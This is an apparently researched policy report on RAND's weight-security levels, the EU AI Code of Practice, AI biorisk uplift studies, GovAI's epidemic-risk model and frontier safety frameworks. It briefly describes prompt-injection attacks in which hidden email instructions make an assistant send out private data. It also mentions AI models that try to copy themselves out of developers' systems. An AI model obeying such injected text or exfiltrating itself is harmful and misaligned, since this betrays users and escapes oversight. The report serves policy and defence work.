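The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. The published scores roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions and are not calculated averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND assigned each safeguard to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. For example, if criminals scored 1 for a method and ordinary state operations scored 3, the defence against it belonged in SL4. RAND then revised the lists in further rounds with the experts. Eight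 of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security tests |
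| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, restricted ways of using the weights, staff screening, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone, eight independent layers |

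Each security level includes the safeguards of all the lower ones. An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if every other one fails. Defending against state attackers takes more of these layers, because states often know of software flaws that nobody else has found.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 differed widely. Some thought SL3's safeguards would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND claims only that a system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, and it judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach that level. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

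### Moving from SL3 to SL4

RAND's SL4 no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware for the most critical protections. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees and a model with one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of weights.

| | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access | At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 can use them freely on an isolated network, and 20 can copy them | The same limits, plus vetting like that for US nuclear weapons staff; no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval |
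| Hardware | Dedicated machines, which may belong to a cloud provider | Physically separate machines with specialised connections; standard cloud services probably can't provide this |
| Security team | 50 people (5 per cent of staff), at least one with experience of state-level attackers | About 100 people, at least ten with such experience |
| Research work | Two people approve each change to sensitive code | Changes to the code that controls access to the weights also wait at least 24 hours |

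The extra cost is proportionally highest for small companies. The security team doubles in this example, but at a developer with 400 employees it would roughly quadruple, from 24 people to about 100, or a quarter of the workforce.

The limit on outgoing data may be an even greater burden. RAND suggests that all the connections from a protected installation should together send out no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights in a year:

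5% × 1,000 gigabytes = 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second

At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to send out the full weights. But a compressed or partial copy may also be useful, so RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the full size. That cuts the time to two years unless the developer also tightens the limit.

The same limit applies to honest users. At six bytes a word, 1,600 bytes a second is about 260 words, so one installation could serve only 26 people at once if each received ten words a second. Compressing the text would raise that number several times. The developer could also build more installations, but each would hold another copy of the weights to guard. RAND acknowledges that the right limit needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some considered it extremely useful and almost harmless to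 normal work, while others considered it ineffective and severely harmful.

Research would slow down too. Even SL3 rules out popular software for debugging models and studying how they work, because it gives the user full access to the weights. At SL4, popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they rely on so much outside code. The developer would have to secure them or write its own. Its security team could also veto product decisions.

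### From company policies to the EU Code

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its planned security measures for more dangerous models drew on RAND's forthcoming report. At ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is not the same as RAND's SL3, the company aimed to harden security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. It promised to publish a fuller list of its measures once RAND's report appeared, but had not done so when it replaced the policy. According to Mitch and colleagues, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its latest model would help someone develop biological weapons.

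*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. In all the policies that METR had studied by August 2024, developers committed to protecting their weights against increasingly sophisticated attackers. According to a review cited by Mitch and colleagues, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on RAND's report, as well as guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) and a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

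Developers of general-purpose AI can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's third draft, of March 2025, would have required developers of models with systemic risk to meet at least RAND's SL3 goal. *Take-Aways (AI)*, from the Swiss legal website datenrecht, lists this concrete target as a change from the previous draft. METR included the same minimum in a template for safety frameworks that it based on the third draft.

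The final Code, of July 2025, instead has each developer define a goal that names the attackers its security should stop and then adopt suitable measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). That summary mentions no minimum level. Developers still start with the attacker and work back to the safeguards, as RAND did, but security engineers commonly plan this way. The change gives developers more freedom and leaves the Commission to judge whether a company has prepared for the right attackers.

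The evidence that RAND influenced the third draft is unusually good because the draft's target, "RAND SL3", is named after RAND's own scale. Anthropic's naming of the report in its own policy is also strong evidence of influence. None of the nine chairs and vice-chairs listed in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) wrote the RAND report, so they were not putting their own scale into the draft. Two of them, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, had worked on AI governance research, which may have made them more receptive to the report.

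RAND's distinctive contribution was a common scale for stating how much protection a company intends to provide. Developers would have protected something as valuable as model weights without RAND, and they had other standards to choose from. The scale's effect on the final EU rules is much harder to show than its effect on the draft.

### RAND's options for the US government

RAND has also had contact with American officials. In the report's acknowledgements, it thanked Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House. At least one senior official therefore knew of the work, though the acknowledgement doesn't show that she acted on it. In October 2025, Mitch and colleagues proposed ways to turn the scale into federal policy. They studied security rules in other sectors, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government,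 the AI industry and cybersecurity.

Under the strictest option, Congress would make security standards compulsory and put an agency in the Commerce Department in charge of them. The basic controls could correspond roughly to SL3. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would also have to achieve results in line with SL3 and SL4, and government teams would try to break into their systems. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours. The worst violations would bring fines starting at $10 million, plus daily penalties until the developer fixed the problem.

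A milder option would require developers to obtain a security authorisation before federal agencies could use their models. The industry could instead certify its own members, or companies could stay self-regulated while the government shared intelligence and helped them vet staff. Mitch and colleagues expect the compulsory standards to provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden. They do not choose between the options, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI could become.

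Their strictest option has the same weakness as other rules based on training compute, because a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would come under the lighter security rules. Many company policies avoid this problem by linking security to what a model can do in tests, though the tests take longer than counting compute and are easier to dispute.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of the standard. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA,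 who do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. A developer that followed it would:

- cut its research network off from all outside networks
- keep the weights in smaller enclaves inside that network, each in a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data
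- use encrypted storage devices for any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit
- build its facilities to the standards for rooms in which US agencies handle secret intelligence
- use AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or has the chip in hand
- sort staff into five grades for vetting and monitoring, and require two people to authorise critical operations
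- screen all incoming data for hidden attacks

These measures go beyond RAND's report by also protecting research secrets and guarding against sabotage. Later work is planned on AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems, which are treated as a form of insider threat.

Several parts of the plan may not work. The protections in current commercial AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and nobody can reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Private companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. The limit on transfers between enclaves could also prevent developers from training one model across several sites, unless engineers find a way to secure long-distance connections against state attackers.

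Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, who have all held senior security posts at AI or cloud companies, advised on both RAND's report and the SL5 draft. Two people from Lahav's company also contributed to the draft. The draft continues RAND's work rather than independently confirming it.

### Audits, evidence and outside scrutiny

No public audit shows which level any developer meets, so outsiders cannot check a company's claim that it is aiming for SL3. RAND did not design the levels for audits and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Publishing the details of a security system would help attackers, but an auditor could publish only the result. The industry certification that Mitch and colleagues describe includes a public register of certified companies.

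The levels also rest on expert judgement. Nobody has tested whether four independent layers stop a state attacker and three do not. Some of RAND's example figures are inconsistent. For one way of giving researchers access at SL3, it suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the weights a year. But it also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and a cap of 50 accounts, which would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model. RAND presents the figures as starting points, and they are best read that way. Better evidence would be hard to get, because the most capable attackers keep their operations secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

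Lahav's role raises a possible conflict of interest. He runs a company that sells security work to AI developers and benefits if they believe they need more of it. This is a reason to examine the costly recommendations for SL4 and SL5 more closely than the basic ones, which are mostly standard practice. RAND did disclose his affiliation and publish its full list of safeguards, and one of its two peer reviewers came from another think tank, CNAS.

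The hardest conflict to resolve is between security and outside scrutiny. RAND's recommendations for SL4 would bar third parties from any access to the weights or the machines that hold them. But some evaluators want to examine models' internals as well as their outputs. Apollo Research's *Global Policy* page lists a May 2026 post arguing that evaluators need this deeper access to keep testing for loss of control. A developer could let evaluators run approved tests through a restricted connection and see only the results, but it would have to build the connection in advance and would control which tests they could run. A government that made SL4 compulsory would therefore need to specify evaluators' access in the same rule.

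## Estimating whether AI makes biological attacks easier

Many safeguards on frontier AI exist partly because people fear that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Such help matters only if it goes beyond what search engines and textbooks already provide. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with other tools. In an uplift study, some participants get an AI model while a control group works without one. RAND used this method to study attack planning, and other researchers later used it to study laboratory work. GovAI has tried to use such results to estimate the yearly probability of an epidemic.

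### RAND's test of attack planning

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested language models from the summer of 2023 in a red-team exercise, in which people play the attackers. Twelve teams of three worked on four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a language model, which RAND identifies only as LLM A or LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

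Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After hearing the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, they scored each plan again. RAND then combined the scores for biological and operational feasibility by taking the square root of their product. One team with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations:

√(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37

An ordinary average would have given 2.88. RAND's method penalises a plan that is weak in either respect, which makes sense because an attack needs both.

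| | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of four teams | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Difference from internet only | – | +0.12 | −0.56 |
| p-value | – | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Taken together, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower, with a p-value of 0.64, so chance could easily explain the difference. No plan reached 7, the start of RAND's "satisfactory" range. RAND concluded that these models could not usefully help plan a biological attack, and that the models' worrying answers mostly repeated what was already online.

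Twelve teams are too few to detect a small effect. Based on the published scores, the 95 per cent range for the effect of having a model runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. RAND therefore could not exclude a modest benefit, but the result is decent evidence that the 2023 models did not turn poor plans into workable ones. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. A third, skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all, but mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully. Its plan also did not go through the formal scoring meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

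LLM A refused many questions, so the scores reflect its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Someone using a stolen copy without safeguards might have got more help from it. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and objects that this may overstate the findings of a study that covered only planning.

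### The dispute about practical skill

Brent and McKelvey (2025) were much more worried in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They challenge the belief that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy. Brent and McKelvey argue that much of it breaks down into smaller abilities that a model can explain. They talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a known virus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

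Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who made a bomb by following online sources. According to the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they say his chemistry was more complex than the lab work of handling animal viruses. But Breivik didn't use a chatbot, so his case is better evidence that determined amateurs can learn than that AI enables them to. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that someone working in a garage would find that their cultures failed, and might not understand why for weeks, if ever.

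The conversations show what the models can explain, but not what a beginner could do with the explanation. Testing that takes a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly gave about half of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. The others had only the internet. Everyone attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

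The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

With only nine successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Other results lean towards a modest benefit:

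- 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

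The trial partly supports both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned on their own to grow cells, a skill thought to require a mentor, which supports Brent and McKelvey. However, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching. The models did worst at assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Those are errors of explicit knowledge, and better models may already make fewer of them.

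Participants also had easier conditions than a real attacker in some ways, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But the trial may have understated what AI could do. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

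The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. A null result suits its members, but the researchers had registered their design in advance and kept the assessors blind, which left little room to influence the main finding.

### Why experts misjudged both the tests and the laboratory

Experts had expected far more people to succeed in the trial. In a related survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) forecast success rates of 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with AI, both of which were too high.

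Another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), found that experts made the opposite error, expecting certain AI capabilities only after 2030 although models already had them. Models passed written tests of biological knowledge much sooner than specialists expected, but helped beginners with laboratory work much less than expected. A company may therefore warn of danger too early if it relies only on written tests, and relying on expert forecasts may lead a government to act too late.

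The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concern that uncertain biological data and varying laboratory conditions make it hard to set a credible baseline for uplift. AI is also becoming harder to separate from other tools. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that people will soon ask AI agents biological questions, and that the agents will run specialised software and explain the results. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND team has been studying whether agents lower the expertise needed to make a weapon, which cannot be determined from the trial of mid-2025 chatbots.

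### GovAI's model of epidemic risk

Even a perfect uplift study, showing for example that AI would let 10 per cent more science graduates make a virus, would not show a minister how much more likely an epidemic would become. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model for GovAI to estimate this. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five, who release a virus that spreads between people and kills more than 10,000. States, larger terrorist groups and diseases such as anthrax would need separate estimates.

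Righetti divides the world's potential attackers into three groups. For each group, the model multiplies four numbers to get the expected attacks a year:

Attacks a year = people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × yearly chance that a capable person tries

It adds up the groups, then multiplies the total by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic (about 20 per cent) and by the deaths in an average epidemic (about 2.5 million).

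The main scenario assumes that AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is a randomised trial showing that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. The second is AI helping graduates write attack plans that average 7 on RAND's nine-point scale.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
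|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus, before and after | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Not stopped, before and after | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people, before and after | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be stopped, but the calculations use it as the share who would not be.)

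For the PhDs before AI, the sum is:

150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.006 attacks a year

The other groups bring the total to about 0.008 attacks a year, or one every 120 years. A fifth of the attacks would cause an epidemic, which gives an annual epidemic risk of 0.16 per cent. After AI crosses the thresholds, the same calculation gives one attack every 18 years and an annual epidemic risk of 1.1 per cent. Righetti also ran simulations that draw each input from a range of plausible values, and these gave similar risks of 0.15 and 1.05 per cent.

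Changing the inputs one at a time shows where the increase comes from:

| Change, each added to the last | Annual epidemic risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| AI helps graduates make a virus | 0.47% |
| AI also helps PhDs and others make one | 0.69% |
| More graduates and others try | 1.14% |

Only about a third of the rise comes from the effect that the laboratory trial in the first threshold would measure. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that AI would help other people too, and that more people would attempt an attack if they thought they could succeed. The planning threshold does not change any number in the table, because Righetti assumes that the lower ability of the additional people who got that far would offset the better plans.

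The yearly chance that a capable person attempts an attack is the most uncertain input. Biological attacks are very rare. Mouton and colleagues count 36 among about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Public records also miss plots that police stopped quietly. Based on those records, the United States has about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The 20 per cent chance that an attack starts an epidemic is another weak point. It relies heavily on private conversations, and Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold it, but it means outsiders can't check one of the most important inputs.

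### How many deaths the model implies

In the headline result, annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Dividing the extra 12,000 deaths by the extra 0.9 percentage points of risk gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, about half the model's assumption of 2.5 million. The figures differ because the headline numbers are medians of many simulations, and medians do not multiply as averages do. A few simulations with enormous epidemics raise the average but barely change the median. Multiplying the inputs directly gives about 24,000 extra deaths a year, twice the headline increase.

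Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

| | Righetti, before and after | Median expert, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out an attack | 89,000, then 981,000 | 75,000, then 350,000 |
| Annual epidemic risk | 0.15%, then 1.05% | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
| Deaths a year | 2,000, then 14,000 | 5,000, then 7,000 |

The experts thought that AI would enable far fewer people. All the reviewers together put the rise in deaths at about 6,000 a year, half Righetti's figure, and the experts alone put it at about 2,000. Righetti calls the reviewers' results similar to the report's own, which is fair given how wide the ranges are. The experts' estimates of deaths after AI crosses the thresholds ranged from 500 to 550,000 a year.

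But the gap matters for the main policy conclusion. Righetti values each life at about $8.75 million, which puts the extra damage at roughly $100 billion a year, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework. At the same value per life, the reviewers' combined figure comes to about $53 billion and the experts' to about $18 billion. Counting deaths alone, whether AI that crosses both thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition therefore depends on whose estimate is used. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's numbers before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

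Hong and colleagues' trial loosely resembles the one that Righetti's first threshold calls for, but most of the participants were undergraduates and their tasks were simpler than making influenza from start to finish. The 95 per cent range for the main result runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, so the mid-2025 models probably fell short of the 10-point threshold. The three studies use different methods but do not come from three separate research groups, because Righetti was also a senior author of the trial and co-wrote the survey with Williams.

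### Reporting standards and early warning

Most uplift studies take place inside AI companies, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. A developer could report that its model "did not provide significant uplift" without saying that the model had refused to answer, or that the control group consisted of experts. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is meant to prevent such omissions. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same test, and how the results affected their conclusions.

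RAND's 2024 report would easily satisfy some of these requests because it gives its scoring scale and all its results. But it does not name the two AI models it tested, so nobody can compare them with later ones. STREAM makes a test's weaknesses easier to spot and gives people who build models like Righetti's better numbers to work with, but a company can still fully describe a test that is uninformative.

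Canary, a joint initiative of RAND and METR, addresses the shortage of independent tests. It aims to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and use them to warn governments early. Measuring models directly is safer than relying on predictions, because the experts expected some capabilities that already existed to arrive only after 2030. To be useful as a warning, the tests would also have to predict what people can do in a laboratory, which the written tests did not do well.

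### Government testing and company safeguards

Governments began to require tests before anyone had good evidence that AI made biological attacks easier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers of the most advanced models to test for biological risks and report the results. Official interest continued after RAND published its final report, with a null finding, three months later. From July 2024, the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory assessed how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). This assessment was consistent with RAND's advice to keep monitoring new models, but it is not evidence that the advice caused it.

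Companies strengthened their safeguards in response to their own assessments. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity* describes how quickly opinion changed. In December 2024, a literature review by researchers from several universities and companies still found no immediate risk from current models. By April 2025, OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment and warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 the following month.

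The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial began work in June, with Opus 4 among their models. Anthropic had already made its decision, so the trial, which is the best available evidence, cannot have influenced it. GovAI's risk model also came out after both companies had acted. The trial's null result does not show that Anthropic was wrong, because the company acted on a danger it could not exclude, and a trial with nine successes could not exclude a moderate danger either.

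Research organisations have had a clearer effect on how people measure the risk than on any particular decision. GovAI's planning threshold draws directly on RAND's work, using its scoring scale and citing the study the scale came from. This shows influence on other researchers, but a government or company still has to adopt the threshold before it affects policy.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

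A would-be attacker who learns everything from a chatbot still needs materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Many do this voluntarily, but some do not screen orders at all.

The 2023 executive order also started work on federal screening standards, again before the uplift studies were complete. The resulting framework required scientists with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screened. The Trump administration ordered a revision in May 2025, and its AI Action Plan that July again called for recipients of federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The existing frameworks do not create binding rules for all private suppliers, which the Belfer Center considers a major gap.

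The case for screening DNA orders depends much less on the disputed studies than the case for restricting AI models does, because screening can stop an attacker whether the knowledge came from a chatbot, a university or YouTube. As a rough estimate from GovAI's model, if better screening halved the share of attackers who get through, it would also halve the annual epidemic risk, from about 1.1 to 0.6 per cent in the scenario with more capable AI.

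Safeguards on chatbots also do not restrict specialised biological software and data that anyone can download. Axios describes a proposal for tiered access, under which only legitimate scientists could use the datasets with the greatest potential for misuse. This would slow some legitimate research and would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

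## GovAI and the rules on developers' safety frameworks

A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities also needs a plan for acting on the results. This plan is called a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily in 2023. Since then, California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish one, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must adopt one. GovAI's researchers proposed similar regulation in July 2023, and one of them later helped draft the Code.

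### The 2023 proposal

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that three problems make the most capable models hard to regulate.

The first is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance rises steadily with compute, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to emerge suddenly, though some researchers dispute this. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as telling it to reason step by step.

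Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. Users find prompts that get around them, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send out the user's private data when it reads the email.

Finally, models proliferate. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that such imitations fall short of the models they copy.

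Many proposed AI laws applied to particular uses, such as policing. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules would apply too late for frontier models, because a developer may release a model without knowing everything it can do, and someone can steal a model before release. They wanted regulation to start during development, and suggested a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcing the standards.

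They also suggested what the standards might contain. Developers would assess each model's risks, let outside experts test it, and keep monitoring it after release, perhaps with a brief reassessment every three months. The assessed risk would determine how they could release it:

- If severe harm is very unlikely, no extra restrictions apply.
- If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer limits who can get the weights and watches closely for perhaps a year.
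- If the model has both dangerous and safe uses, the developer blocks the dangerous ones and may have to check customers' identities.
- If the developer can't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it doesn't release the model and considers deleting it.

The enforcement options ranged from voluntary certification to fines and, most strictly, government licences. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine, while a licence to develop one would be closer to the special certificate experimental aircraft need in the United States. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. In a footnote they quoted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who was less hesitant: "I think we need a licensing regime".

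### The charge of entrenching large developers

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, replied within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power in unsustainable ways, and he wanted openness and broad consultation instead. Anderljung and colleagues had thanked him in their paper for his feedback, so they knew at least some of his views before they published.

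Critics had another reason for suspicion because the paper was co-written by staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that could afford a licence more easily than a start-up could. OpenAI's *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) presents the paper as one of the company's own publications.

The paper had conceded much of this, warning that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their new powers, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise could end up serving it. It proposed action against abuses of market dominance, wide access to low-risk systems, and subsidies to help smaller developers comply. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank where one of the lead authors worked, also accepted that critics had reasonably called licensing anti-competitive. It added that courts could hold developers liable for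 some harms even if they had met their licence conditions, so that compliance would not become a box-ticking exercise.

This reply is fair but incomplete. Competition law and subsidies would have to come from separate legislation, and a government might pass the licensing law without them. Howard's alternative also has a drawback, because nobody can recall an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous.

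### How a safety framework works

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2024 paper, describes these frameworks as risk management policies. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help science graduates make a virus. Under a typical framework it would go through four steps:

1. It sets a threshold, such as a model that gives graduates substantial help with the hardest stages of the work.
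2. It evaluates the model against that threshold. According to METR, companies intend to do this during training as well as before and after deployment.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, or may have, the company applies the safeguards it has assigned to that level. Some restrict what users can get from the model, and others protect the weights from theft.
4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed. If they are not, the company should delay the release or stop development.

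The company usually decides every step alone, including where to set the threshold. In a survey that GovAI ran with the OECD, experts generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together.

Published frameworks are often vague where it matters most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 of them, found that companies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it is unclear who could veto a release. For loss of control over a model, they mostly describe open research questions instead of safeguards.

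MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, makes a more basic criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). It says a framework should estimate the total risk to society, including the chance that the company fails to anticipate or detect a dangerous capability. Almost none do. Such estimates would be very uncertain, as GovAI's model of epidemic risk shows, but a company that never makes one can't say how much risk it is accepting.

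Outsiders can compare companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, and again gives Anthropic the highest overall grade. Grades based on a company's documents and survey answers don't show whether its staff follow its framework.

### Drafting the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice explains how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, public bodies and civil society groups could take part in the discussions. Three working groups produced the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. GovAI's Markus Anderljung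 and Stanford's Anka Reuel were Schaake's vice-chairs.

They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Under its safety chapter, a company adopts a safety framework and reports to the Commission's AI Office on each covered model before release. It must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for other risks. The company has to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

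The drafters dropped the SL3 minimum for protecting model weights. They also dropped the requirement that every company assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and by the third draft had made that assessment optional.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that AI companies had privileged access to the drafters, including separate workshops. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the drafts made protections for fundamental rights voluntary. Industry complained that the rules were too strict. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to postpone major parts of the Act for two years. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

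These complaints are compatible. The model developers had more contact with the drafters than most participants did and got some of the changes they wanted, but the result still required more of them than they would have chosen. The drafters needed technical facts that only the developers had, but could have published what each company asked for, which would have made it easier to tell expert advice from lobbying.

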